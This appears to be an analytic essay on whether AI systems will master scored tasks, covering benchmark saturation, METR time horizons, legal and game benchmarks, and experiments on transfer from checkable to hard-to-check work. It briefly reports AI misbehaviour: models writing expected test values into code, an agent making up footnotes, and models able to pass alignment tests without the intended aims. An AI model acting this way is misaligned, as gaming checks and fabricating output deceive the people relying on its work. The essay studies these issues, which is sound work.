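AI scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering subjects from genetics to international law, rose close to the maximum, as usually happens with such tests. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that guessing earns 25%, while GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 86.4% in 2023, and GPT-4.1 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so no system can score much above 93% without cheating, and developers have stopped reporting results.

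Scores have risen faster on later tests. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple turn-based games in which the player has to work out the controls, rules and goal without instructions. People can solve every game, but the leading models initially scored under 1%. The table shows later scores. Its figures come from ARC Prize's leaderboard and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, except the 70.3%, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes from ARC Prize in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

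| Model | Standard set-up | Set-up adapted to OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | 7.8% | |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

In the standard set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. In the adapted one, it also keeps its hidden reasoning between requests, and OpenAI's software condenses the history when it gets too long. OpenAI found that the same two changes raised the score of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. The rise from 7.8% to 99.9% therefore reflects both a better model and better memory, an objection raised in The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The standard column shows the effect of the model alone, and its rise from 7.8% to 62.7% in under two months is still very large.

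There are arguments for using either column. The adapted set-up is the closer comparison with people, who don't lose their train of thought between moves. But ARC Prize thinks an AI with fully general abilities should manage with notes alone. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to keep needing more moves than people, even in games they could finish, but in the adapted set-up Astra needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of the levels.

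METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, has had trouble finding tasks that are long enough. It measures a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the researchers fit a curve to the model's successes and failures. One way to write such a curve is

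P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon, and b determines how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. At t = h the formula gives one half. In the figures that Lee reports, h was 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, about 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

The fit works only if the suite contains enough tasks that the model fails. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number taking eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. A month later, METR (2026) described the larger suite as nearly saturated. The margin of error for Opus 4.6's horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours, and a METR researcher told Lee that adding or removing one task could have moved the estimate to 8 or 20 hours. Since May, METR has warned that it can't reliably measure horizons above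 16 hours with those tasks.

Forecasters also had trouble keeping up. In mid-January, Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, predicted that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026. Seven weeks later, she called that prediction much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

Longer tasks are expensive to add. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost $8,000 or more, and METR would have to find someone with the right skills and a month to spare. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, while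 models do worse on tasks that need judgement than on coding.

AI seems further from mastering legal work. Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms, built a benchmark in which an agent produces legal documents from a set of files. Todd reports that GPT-5.4 completed none of the tasks in March 2026 and that GPT-6.2 completed about 16% in November. The two figures come from different versions of the benchmark, and Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), which gives the November results, warns against comparing them. Between the versions, Harvey removed 17 criteria that no answer could have met, and Vals AI fixed faults in the software around the models. Some of the improvement therefore probably comes from a better test.

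The scoring rule also hides how much of each task the models get right. Two AI judges compare each piece of work with a list of criteria, and a task counts as complete only if the work meets every one. The leading model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, met 96.3% of the criteria but completed only 27.1% of the tasks. If a model had an independent 96.3% chance of meeting each criterion, it would complete about 27% of tasks with 35 criteria each (0.963³⁵ ≈ 0.27). At 99% per criterion, it would complete about 70%. A small gain in quality could therefore look like a sudden breakthrough. Real errors come in clusters, so this calculation is only a rough guide.

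Developers can also train a model directly to meet such a list of criteria. Morano (2026), in *GLM-5.1 Trained Into Top Legal AI Model, Outperforms GPT-5.5*, reports that extra training for legal work raised the share of criteria an open model met from 85.3% to 91.3%.

The legal results also show that a model can rank at the top on one scored task and near the bottom on another. Meta's Muse Spark Open completed 25% of the legal tasks but scored 0.42% on ARC-AGI-3, while Claude Fable 5.2 completed 5% of the legal tasks and scored 97.7% on ARC-AGI-3.

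The most striking success was on an open mathematics problem rather than a benchmark. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem is to determine whether a smooth flow can break down. OpenAI's computer-checked proof shows that when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, the flow can break down, with speeds becoming infinite. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours, which is about a century of work for one agent running day and night.

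The pass-or-fail score on the finished proof gave the agents no feedback while they were working on it. But a proof checker can also certify lemmas, the intermediate results that mathematicians use to build a proof. A large team can rely on any lemma that passes, regardless of who produced it. Few other fields have a form of partial credit that is so hard to fake.

The credit is in dispute. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, a person had already done part of the job by picking out a promising route, which may have made the search feasible. Terence Tao reported in November 2026 that Buckmaster and Alpöge, with a lot of help from AI, had proved that a flow can break down without outside force.

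### Whether the tests were bound to fall

One objection to this record is that people chose tests that AI was likely to master. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) compares benchmarking to searching under a streetlight, because it favours clean tasks that are quick to grade, a bias Wei also noted. Researchers also select tasks by difficulty, because a benchmark can't rank models if they all score zero or all score 100%. On the Epoch AI podcast, Greg Burnham, who leads the institute's benchmarking, recommends trying a few hard examples early and moving to another project if models already solve them. The tasks that remain are just beyond the best current models, and it would be surprising if they stayed out of reach for long.

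The preference for tasks that are easy to grade doesn't weaken the middle reading of the first premise, which covers only such tasks. The preference for tasks of the right difficulty is a more serious problem, and the best reply is to look at tasks that nobody chose that way. For example, the Clay Institute picked the Navier–Stokes problem in 2000 without considering language models.

MirrorCode, a benchmark by Epoch AI and METR, is another such case, because its designers wanted tasks they could make harder almost without limit. An agent gets the documentation of an existing program and can run the program, but can't see its code. It has to write a new program that behaves the same way. Tom Adamczewski, who led the work, says on the podcast that models saturated many of the tasks while the benchmark was still in development. The hardest task they could definitely do was to reproduce a program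 of about 16,000 lines of code, which Adamczewski guesses would take an engineer without AI several weeks. The models had not managed the hardest programs, which have about 100,000 lines.

These examples have their own selection effect. AI solutions to famous problems are widely reported, but no one publishes a list of the problems on which thousands of agents spent days and found nothing, so the success rate on open problems is unknown.

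Developers may also target particular tests. *How to game the METR plot* points out that 14 prompts did much to shape the discussion of AI progress in 2025, and that METR had made their topics public. A developer could train on similar tasks, perhaps without meaning to, and its model's time horizon would grow. If that explained most of AI's success on scored tasks, the ones that get no public attention would stay unsolved.

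Some evidence suggests, however, that models also improve at tasks developers haven't trained them for. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) reports that models have improved at a set of puzzles from a game Epoch has never named, although developers are unlikely to have trained for that game. Models also do nearly as well on MirrorCode in rare programming languages as in common ones. Scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together too. Epoch says this may be because models have a general ability or because developers work on every domain at once, but it doesn't choose between the two explanations. Only a general ability would carry over to tasks that no developer has thought of.

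Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of claims about AI, makes a more basic objection in *OpenAI’s amazing — but vastly oversold — new model Astra*. He accuses enthusiasts of the fallacy of composition, inferring that something is true of a whole because it is true of some parts. The objection is fair against anyone who concludes from one great proof that AI can do all intellectual work. It has less force against a claim limited to tasks that are easy to grade, because the training method gives a reason to expect success on those tasks in particular.

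### Evals that resist

In July 2026 Epoch AI seemed to have found a scored task that models could not learn. *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) introduced EBR-bench, in which a model plays Earthborne Rangers, an obscure card game about exploring a wilderness. The score is the number of objectives completed, out of 21. The models played 10 or 30 games in a row, could take notes, and knew that only the last fifth of the games would count. An experienced human player scored 20. The models scored far less and did not improve over 30 games.

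The models took too much fatigue, the game's form of damage, which uses up the player's cards and ends the day early. An expert takes about 0.6 points per round, random play leads to 3.5, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both took 2.1. The models also tried few of the possible decks, although the choice of deck can double the best achievable score. When Epoch gave them a strategy guide, they completed only 2 to 3.5 more objectives. Epoch concluded that AI systems can't always optimise their way towards a goal, even with a concrete metric. This contradicts the middle reading of the first premise.

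This exception lasted two months. According to *Benjamin Ou*, Epoch AI's page summarising that researcher's reports, GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on more than half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card. This was fair play, since the best human player had used the card too. But the card lets a player skip much of the planning that Epoch wanted to measure, so Epoch banned it and now publishes scores from games without it. Leading models now score above the median person on average and occasionally match the best person, according to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*.

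AI models have improved less at learning from practice, which the benchmark was meant to measure. Epoch measures this by comparing a model that gets ten games with one that gets only two. At the time of an outside audit in July, the extra games did not improve results, or even made them worse. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives from the extra games in one set-up, and other leading models gained two or three.

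Many scored tasks are still unsolved. The best models beat the computer game Slay the Spire more than 90% of the time on its easiest setting, but at most 20% of the time on its hardest. The leading model fails nearly three quarters of the legal tasks. These failures only show what AI can't do today, and every earlier list of unsolved tasks has grown shorter. But no unsolved task could ever refute the claim that AI will *eventually* master every scored task, so the claim isn't very useful without a deadline or a budget.

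The budget may be the harder limit. Epoch's experiments tend to show that letting a model think for longer brings logarithmic gains at best, so each further improvement of the same size costs a multiple of the one before. If every tenfold increase in spending adds ten points to a score, reaching 90% costs a thousand times as much as reaching 60%. A task that AI could master in principle can therefore be too expensive in practice, although better models and cheaper computing keep lowering the price.

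### High scores and useful work

A programming benchmark usually counts a change to software as correct if it passes the tests. But the people who maintain the software have to read the new code, fit it in with the rest and repair it years later, so they may reject a change that passes every test if it is hard to follow or duplicates existing code. METR found that AI agents perform substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole than when it is scored automatically. METR also warns that its tasks resemble work a new hire could do without knowing the project, and that most real jobs are messier.

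OpenAI tried to close this gap with GDPval, a set of realistic tasks from many occupations, built with help from hundreds of experts. A February 2026 Epoch AI article noted that GPT-5.2 had already reached parity with industry experts on GDPval, while AI's effects on the economy remained muted. Its writer then gave AI agents three tasks from work. Claude Code built a working copy of an interactive economic model, but many of its predictions were far from the original's. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article that still had so many small faults after two rounds of comments that rewriting it seemed easier than fixing them. ChatGPT Atlas copied a finished article into a publishing tool but made up the footnotes.

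Those models are now several generations old, and demand has grown since. Todd reports that spending on AI for legal work roughly tripled in 2026. Ken Griffin, who runs a large hedge fund, called AI output mostly "garbage" in January. Four months later, he said agents were doing in hours or days work that had taken people with advanced degrees weeks or months. But Epoch's polling in August found that people who use AI at work still mostly use it for part of a task.

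Where it has been measured, the gap looks more like a delay than a permanent barrier. Epoch's article cites a finding that time horizons for operating a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter than METR's headline figures. But the computer-use horizons have been growing at about the same rate, roughly two doublings a year. A factor of 40 is 5.3 doublings and a factor of 100 is 6.6, so at that rate the lag is about three years. This estimate assumes that the trend continues, and it covers only work that people can score well enough to plot a trend.

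None of this refutes the first premise, which is only about scores. If high scores are worth less than they seem, that is a problem for the third premise.

### Which reading the evidence supports

If "any" covers only the fixed benchmarks now published, the claim that AI will master any task with a score looks close to certain. A handful may take longer than expected because an answer key is wrong or because no developer cares about the subject.

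The evidence also supports the middle reading, that AI will master any task with a cheap automatic grader, but only under certain conditions. Models must sometimes succeed at the task, or developers must be able to find easier versions or forms of partial credit that lead up to it. Someone must also pay for the attempts. EBR-bench and the unnamed game suggest that the task need not be popular. When the conditions hold, the cases so far are consistent with mastery within months to a few years. When a model almost never succeeds and nobody can break the task into parts, neither the training method nor past cases give much reason to expect mastery.

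There is little evidence that AI will master every test anyone could design, because almost all of its successes come from tasks that are quick and cheap to grade. Models have hardly ever been trained or tested on tasks that take, for example, two years to score.

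## Whether training on checkable tasks improves work that is hard to check

*Transfer* occurs when training a model on some tasks improves its performance on tasks it did not train on. The argument's third premise depends on transfer because much of research is slow or costly to grade. Developers can also train directly on hard-to-check work with a noisier grader. The argument depends more on transfer the less well this works.

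### Worse, slower or stuck

People who doubt AI's ability to do hard-to-check work tend to conflate three claims, which are that AI is worse at this work, that it improves at it more slowly, and that it will stop improving before it matches skilled people. Hardly anyone disputes the first claim, but it doesn't imply the other two, as an example with invented numbers shows.

Suppose skill at checkable tasks, on a scale from 0 to 100, follows the S-shaped curve 100/(1 + e^−(t−2)), where t is time in years. Skill at hard-to-check tasks might follow the same curve two years later, 100/(1 + e^−(t−4)), or a curve that levels off at 60, such as 60/(1 + e^−(t−3.4)).

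| Year | Checkable | Hard to check, two years behind | Hard to check, plateau at 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 27 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 50 | 12 | 12 |
| 3 | 73 | 27 | 24 |
| 4 | 88 | 50 | 39 |
| 5 | 95 | 73 | 50 |
| 6 | 98 | 88 | 56 |

For the first two years nobody could tell the lag from the plateau, because in both cases AI is much worse at hard-to-check tasks than at checkable ones. The gap later narrows if it is a lag but persists if it is a plateau.

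The lagging skill also looks slow at first. Between years 1 and 2 it gains 7 points while the checkable skill gains 23, yet each takes exactly two years to climb from 12 to 50. Whether a skill really improves more slowly depends on how long it takes to climb between the same two scores, not on its gains in the same year. The gap between the two skills is misleading too, because under a pure lag it widens from 10 points to 46 in year 3, then shrinks back to 10 by year 6.

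### Todd's case for a short lag

Todd thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on hard-to-check tasks. Todd argues that verifiability is a matter of degree, so the usual training methods still work on these tasks but take longer, and that some skill transfers from tasks that are easier to check. Research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average, Todd allows, though probably still fast. Todd expects that four more years of existing trends would likely produce AI that is superhuman at many hard-to-check tasks. It could happen sooner if someone discovers more efficient ways of learning, which Todd thinks is probably a checkable task itself. That last claim assumes the argument's second premise, that enough of AI research can be scored, so it can't also support the argument.

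Most of Todd's evidence consists of rising trends, including scores on TasteVal, a test of how efficiently models design experiments, and side-by-side ratings of models' creative writing. Todd also cites the book market, where about 20% of books in 2026 are more than a quarter AI-generated. These books bring in about 10% of revenue, up from almost nothing in 2023. Readers are willing to buy them, but on average each earns less than half as much as a book with less AI text. In a New York Times quiz, readers preferred AI-generated text to that of authors such as Cormac McCarthy and Ursula Le Guin more than half the time. A quiz can only compare short passages, so it is weak evidence of whether a model can write a coherent novel.

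Two tests from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, are closer to the kind of judgement that research needs.

### Grading arguments

The better documented of the two is LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation). *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of 560 texts that each defend a position in decision theory, philosophy or AI risk, and 1,461 arguments against them. Experts rated each argument using a detailed rubric. A model rates the same arguments and is scored on how closely its ratings match the experts'. People agree more readily on whether a particular objection to a philosophical position is good than on whether the position itself is true, which they may never settle.

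The score, as Epoch AI explains, is 100 times the Pearson correlation between the model's overall ratings and the experts' average ratings:

r = Σ(mᵢ − m̄)(eᵢ − ē) / √(Σ(mᵢ − m̄)² × Σ(eᵢ − ē)²)

Here mᵢ is the model's rating of argument i, eᵢ is the experts' rating, and m̄ and ē are the averages over all the arguments. A model scores 100 if its ratings have a perfect positive linear relation to the experts' ratings, and 0 if they have no linear relation. Because the formula subtracts the averages, rating every argument too high by the same amount does not lower a model's score.

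Human ratings are noisy, so Cooper and colleagues estimate that even a model with the best possible judgement would score only about 85. This makes "parity with experts" ambiguous, because a model could match a typical expert while scoring well below that ceiling. If a perfect judge correlates at 0.85 with one expert's ratings, quality accounts for about 72% of the variation in those ratings (0.85²), and a second expert with equally large and independent errors would score about 72. Todd extrapolates the trend to parity in the first half of 2028. Cooper and colleagues, writing in August 2026, loosely expected LMCA to begin saturating about a year later.

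LMCA has a narrower scope than Todd's conclusion. Emery Cooper rated all but 16 of the arguments, so a high score means agreeing with one researcher and a few colleagues. When several people rated the same argument, they agreed with each other much more than models agreed with them, which suggests that the ratings reflect more than Cooper's taste. But a model with better judgement than the experts would lose points wherever it disagreed with them. LMCA can therefore show models catching up with experts but not overtaking them, so the forecast of superhuman skill needs other evidence.

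The test is also limited to how well models judge arguments, and doesn't measure how well they produce them. Cooper and colleagues have a method for testing this, in which one model writes a new objection and another rates it after seeing examples with human ratings, but those results don't yet count towards their index. Judging still matters, because a good judge can serve as a grader in training. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports that simple fine-tuning (a little extra training on examples) can draw out models' ability to evaluate such arguments, and proposes using the method to develop reward models, which do this grading. If that works, conceptual reasoning will be easier to check, and progress in it will depend less on transfer from checkable tasks.

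The wider index gives LMCA a weight of 60% and splits the rest equally between a multiple-choice test of decision theory and a test of logical consistency, which checks, for example, whether a model ever calls "A and B" more probable than A alone. Scores on the index have risen in a roughly straight line since late 2024, and in August the best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6 against an estimated ceiling of 91. Models have nearly saturated the multiple-choice test, which has an answer key, but are well below the ceiling on LMCA. This fits the claim that they are worse where answers are hard to check. But they are also well below the ceiling on consistency, which a program can check, so the difficulty of the tests must account for part of the difference.

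### Commenting on research notes

In Redwood's other test, models comment on research notes about AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend. People then grade the comments. Todd reports results similar to those on LMCA. Unlike LMCA, this test requires models to produce work of their own. But commenting on a colleague's notes is a small part of research, since the colleague has already picked the problem and written down a line of thought. The graders also judged how promising a comment looked, not whether it improved the research.

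A third test of judgement about AI safety gives a less encouraging result. In August 2026, Baig and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5 did little better than chance on *TASTE*, the benchmark of paired research proposals, while scores on conceptual arguments were climbing steadily. All three tests cover much the same subject and use human opinion as the standard. Models have therefore progressed much further on some hard-to-check skills than on others. A model might be good at criticising a written argument and still be poor at guessing which experiments will be worth running.

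### The case for a lasting gap

The philosopher Toby Ord took the opposite view from Todd's in June 2026, arguing that hard-to-check skills follow a different curve, with a lower plateau. The way these skills are graded could explain such a curve. If training rewards whatever human judges prefer, progress should stall once the judges can no longer tell a better answer from a worse one. Theorem proving doesn't have this limit, because a proof checker works just as well on a proof that no person could have found. One reply is that hard-to-check work is also eventually tested by its results. A business makes money or fails, and other researchers use an idea or ignore it. Such feedback is slow and noisy, but it doesn't require anyone to recognise quality in advance.

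In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Patel asked why there might still be no superintelligence in 2036, barring political shocks or a ban. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, answered that AI might become extremely good at everything people put into a benchmark or training environment, while a persistent gap between those settings and real work held back everything else. This would prolong what Yao calls the "utility problem", in which AI passes famous tests and the economy hardly changes. Millidge thinks this outcome is unlikely because reinforcement learning already generalises to some extent in practice.

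John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now at Thinking Machines, agreed with Millidge's account and added a mechanism. Each new model catches up with people in some areas, but research projects then get stuck wherever the model has worse judgement or can't check its own work well enough. A model can write far more code than a person without making that person a hundred times more productive. Users are amazed by each new model, but within about a month it starts to seem dumb. Schulman finds it hard to predict how many more times this will happen. The cycle would fit the lag curve if it repeats only a few more times, and the plateau if it never ends.

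Kapoor and colleagues see "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They point out that most evaluations of progress towards AI that improves itself can't reveal such a chasm, because they use tasks whose success is easy to verify. In their own first test, agents carried out open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. That is good evidence of a gap, but a single test can't show that the gap is growing. Even a growing gap could reflect a pure lag, since the sketch above shows a gap growing for three years under one. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test regularly with better models, and the series of results could settle the matter.

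Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, takes an intermediate position. In an August interview with Patel, transcribed in StationLM's *Ryan Greenblatt* (2026), Greenblatt describes training a model on many small, scored research tasks, such as getting a tiny language model to a given loss faster. Greenblatt expects the transfer to full-scale AI research to be "pretty good, but not amazing". Greenblatt thinks models will lack taste in the details, such as a feel for which experiments to run and which training approaches will work, more than they lack some deep insight.

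Patel objected that even in mathematics, AI had proved specific results but had not invented anything like group theory, the branch of algebra that studies symmetry. Greenblatt answered that founding group theory is among the greatest achievements in mathematics, and that models already produce smaller inventions of the same kind, such as a new construction that gives a useful way of thinking about a problem. If invention does come in degrees, the absence of great new theories is consistent both with continued progress and with models never getting past the smaller inventions.

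### What happens when only the training changes

Trends in commercial models can't establish how much improvement on checkable tasks transfers to hard-to-check ones, because developers train those models on many kinds of tasks at once. Researchers have therefore run controlled experiments on small open models, where they can change one part of the training at a time.

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) ran the most informative experiment, reported in *Where and What to Reward?*. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with about four billion parameters, on 5,000 prompts each with the same procedure, varying only the prompts and the grader. The grader was either a program that compared the final answer with a key, or a *reward model*, an AI grader trained on people's preferences between answers. They then tested every copy on mathematics and on two benchmarks of open-ended conversation, AlpacaEval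 2 and Arena-Hard, where another AI model judges whether an answer beats a reference answer.

| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Mathematics, answer key | 79.8% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8% | 34.3% | 65.8% |
| Conversation, reward model | 79.2% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

Training on mathematics alone made the model far better at conversation. It produced 45% of the gain that training directly on conversation did on AlpacaEval 2, and 71% on Arena-Hard. Learning to reply instead of continuing the text can't explain all of the gain, because a copy trained to imitate 5,000 example conversations scored only 2.6% on AlpacaEval 2. Training on conversation, which used no answer keys, also raised the mathematics score almost as much as training on mathematics did.

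More checkable training didn't close the remaining gap. General-Reasoner-4B, an earlier model trained on 46 times as many checkable questions from many subjects, scored 30.3% and 65.0% on the two conversation benchmarks, about the same as the copy trained on 5,000 mathematics problems. Training the same starting model with the reward model raised its score to 61.2%, so the apparent plateau is a limit on transfer rather than on what the model can do. On checkable tasks, 1,000 prompts were enough for most of the gain, but the gains in conversation kept growing as Yin and colleagues added conversation prompts.

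The grading is the weak point. An AI model that imitates human preferences trained the best copy, and another AI judge scored it, so some of the improvement may be skill at getting high scores from AI judges. When Yin and colleagues discounted length and formatting on Arena-Hard, the copy trained on conversation still led the one trained on mathematics by 77.0% to 62.8%, but that check would miss subtler biases. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) reports that off-the-shelf AI judges, and even generated rubrics, systematically score expert human writing lower than fluent model prose. Training against such a judge could raise a model's score while making its writing worse.

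Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, examined more than 20 open models that were good at mathematics and found that most had failed to carry their gains over to other subjects. The training method made the biggest difference. To isolate its effect, they trained copies of a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. One copy learned by reinforcement learning from the answers alone, while others imitated a stronger model's worked solutions. Reinforcement learning raised the score on a planning benchmark from 10.7% to 65.4% and barely changed the score for following instructions, which went from 69.2% to 70.0%. Imitation did as well on planning but lowered the instruction-following score to about 42%. So training can improve a model in a checkable subject while making it worse at other tasks, though reinforcement learning seems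 to avoid most of that loss.

The study's summary measure makes the transfer look larger than it was. The *transferability index* is the average relative gain on other benchmarks, divided by the average relative gain in mathematics and multiplied by 100. For benchmarks that don't require much reasoning, the copy trained by reinforcement learning scored 29.3. Most of that comes from a single benchmark of questions about a conversation, where the score rose from 10.0% to 28.2%, a relative gain of 182%. The relative gains on the other three were 9%, 1% and 14%, and without the outlier the index would be about 5. Every benchmark in the study, including the one for planning, also has right answers, so the results show transfer from one checkable subject to others, not to work that is hard to check, such as planning a year of research.

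Writing is a stricter test, and training on checkable tasks improves it less. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) reports that models trained partly on general prompts beat Huan and colleagues' mathematics-only model by a large margin on chat and writing benchmarks. The paper's 14-billion-parameter model also did better in mathematics, scoring 92.4% on MATH500 compared with 87.8% for the mathematics-only model.

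Training on checkable rewards can also worsen qualities that the grader doesn't measure. According to *Right in the Right Way* (2026), models trained with RLVR to fix bugs tend to rewrite whole functions where a human programmer would change as little as possible. A method that combined checkable rewards with examples of human work raised the share of bugs fixed from 50% to 65% and kept the edits small. In story writing, the same method raised the win rate against human stories from 2% to 22%.

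Skills seem to transfer further when the new work is similar to the training tasks. *Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes models that were trained on mathematical proofs with textbooks and then tested on learning from unfamiliar material. They gained 4.5 percentage points on reasoning with specialist knowledge and 1.2 on applying a system of rules, but did not reliably improve at carrying out a prescribed procedure. The paper suggests this is because proof training rewards valid derivations, whereas following a procedure requires attention to many detailed constraints. *From RLVR to RLSVR* (2026) reports that R-Zero and Absolute Zero, two methods that train a model on problems it generates itself, also brought larger gains on verifiable tasks than on other tasks.

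Direct training can make up some of the difference. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), a four-billion-parameter model trained on creative writing, with rubrics as the grader, beat its earlier version in 73.9% of comparisons. Its win rate against a model more than three times its size rose from 1.8% to 27.9%. But on another writing benchmark, the three AI judges gave widely different estimates of its improvement, at 577, 524 and 105 Elo points. On the usual Elo scale, a 577-point lead means winning about 97% of the time, and a 105-point lead about 65%.

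Together, the experiments favour Greenblatt's view over either extreme. Training on mathematics improves open-ended work, often by a lot, but leaves a shortfall that more training on mathematics has not removed. The experiments are weaker evidence about the leading models, which are far larger and may generalise better, and none of them measured how well models choose research problems.

### Telling a lag from a plateau

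Two different plateaus are in dispute, and they need different tests. One is a limit on how much training on checkable tasks improves open-ended work. To look for it, researchers could train increasingly capable models only on checkable tasks, with growing amounts of training, and have experts compare the models' open-ended work without knowing which model produced it. If the experts' ratings levelled off while scores on new checkable tasks kept rising, this training alone would not be enough to keep improving open-ended work. If the larger models levelled off at a higher rating, or not at all, the limits found in the small-model experiments would matter much less.

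The other is a limit on the skill itself, however developers train it. LMCA can test for such a limit in judging arguments, because it has an estimated ceiling. A score near 85 would rule out a low plateau for that skill. A score that stayed at 70 for two years, while new models kept improving at checkable tasks, would be hard to reconcile with Todd's short lag. In the sketch, a lag and a plateau that look identical in year 2 are 23 points apart by year 5, so a few years of consistent measurement should be enough to tell them apart.

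Researchers have to use outcomes to grade work that is beyond expert level. For example, they could collect a hundred research proposals, have a model and a group of experts each choose the ten most promising, and then carry out all hundred. If the model's choices led to better results than the experts' choices, and did so again with a fresh set of proposals, this would show that the model's judgement had not plateaued at the human level. Carrying out the rejected proposals would be expensive, but without their results, researchers could not tell whether the chosen proposals succeeded because they were well chosen or because the whole batch was good.

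## Which parts of AI research can be scored

The argument's second premise is that AI research, or enough of it, can be scored. This research ranges from speeding up a few lines of code to deciding how to spend a year's computing budget, so the premise may hold for some tasks and not others. Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers about their daily work. All eight expected automation over the following five years to focus on implementation, such as coding and debugging, rather than on forming hypotheses or analysing results. Debugging looked easier to automate partly because it is easier to verify, since one can check whether the error recurs.

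Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) breaks down a leading AI company's research more finely, into more than sixty tasks, and rates from 0 to 5 how far current AI automates each. The list is modelled on O\*NET, a database of the tasks that make up American jobs. Epoch AI drew it up because forecasters tend to extrapolate whatever is easiest to measure, and it points out that adjusting a small model is different from coordinating five projects without a clear criterion for success.

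The table lists nine tasks and gives rough orders of magnitude for their costs and delays. Compute means computing power. Post-training is the training that turns a model that can only continue text into a useful assistant or agent.

| Task | Available score | Cost of one score | Delay | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster low-level code | Running time, provided the output stays the same | Cents | Seconds to minutes | Tests cover only some inputs |
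| Lower training loss at fixed compute | Loss on unseen text | About $1 for a tiny model, millions for a large one | Minutes to months | Gains on small models may vanish on large ones |
| Data filtering | Loss or benchmark results of a model trained on the selected text | One training run | Hours to days | Favours text that resembles the benchmark |
| Post-training | Benchmark results and graders' ratings | Tens to thousands of dollars | Hours to days | Ignores abilities outside the benchmarks |
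| Experiment design | Compute used to reach a set result | A series of training runs | Days | Needs a goal that already has a metric |
| Reading results | Accuracy in predicting withheld results or finding planted bugs | Little, if the results exist | Minutes to hours | Real surprises differ from planted ones |
| Decisions on the largest runs | The finished model's results | Tens of millions of dollars or more | Months | Few tries, and nobody runs the alternative |
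| Choosing problems | Experts' opinions, or later use of the work | An hour of reading, or a whole project | Hours, or years | Opinions may be wrong, and use comes too late |
| Judging whether a model is aligned | Behaviour in tests, but no trusted score for aims | Small to moderate | Hours to weeks | A model can pass without having the intended aims |

Low-level code comes closest to being perfectly scorable. When a model's arithmetic on a GPU is reprogrammed, a grader can check that the new program gives the same output as the old one, within rounding error, and time how much faster it runs. The grader still needs careful design. A guest on an earlier episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast described models that work out what a test will check and write the expected values straight into their code.

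Data filtering can also be scored, even though choosing good text sounds like a matter of judgement. A researcher can train the same model on two selections of text and compare the results. Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, spent up to about $100,000 on GPU time to find out why the first stage of training, on large amounts of text, had improved between 2019 and 2026. Better data explained more of the progress than better model designs did. The data had improved mainly through better filtering and better synthetic text, which machine learning researchers can work on without experts in other fields. The study used public datasets, so companies' private data could have improved for other reasons.

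For experiment design, Todd cites TasteVal, in which a model plans experiments towards a goal such as tuning another model for a particular task. A model with better taste reaches the same performance with less compute. The score requires a target performance level, so it doesn't cover an experiment meant to find out why a training run went wrong.

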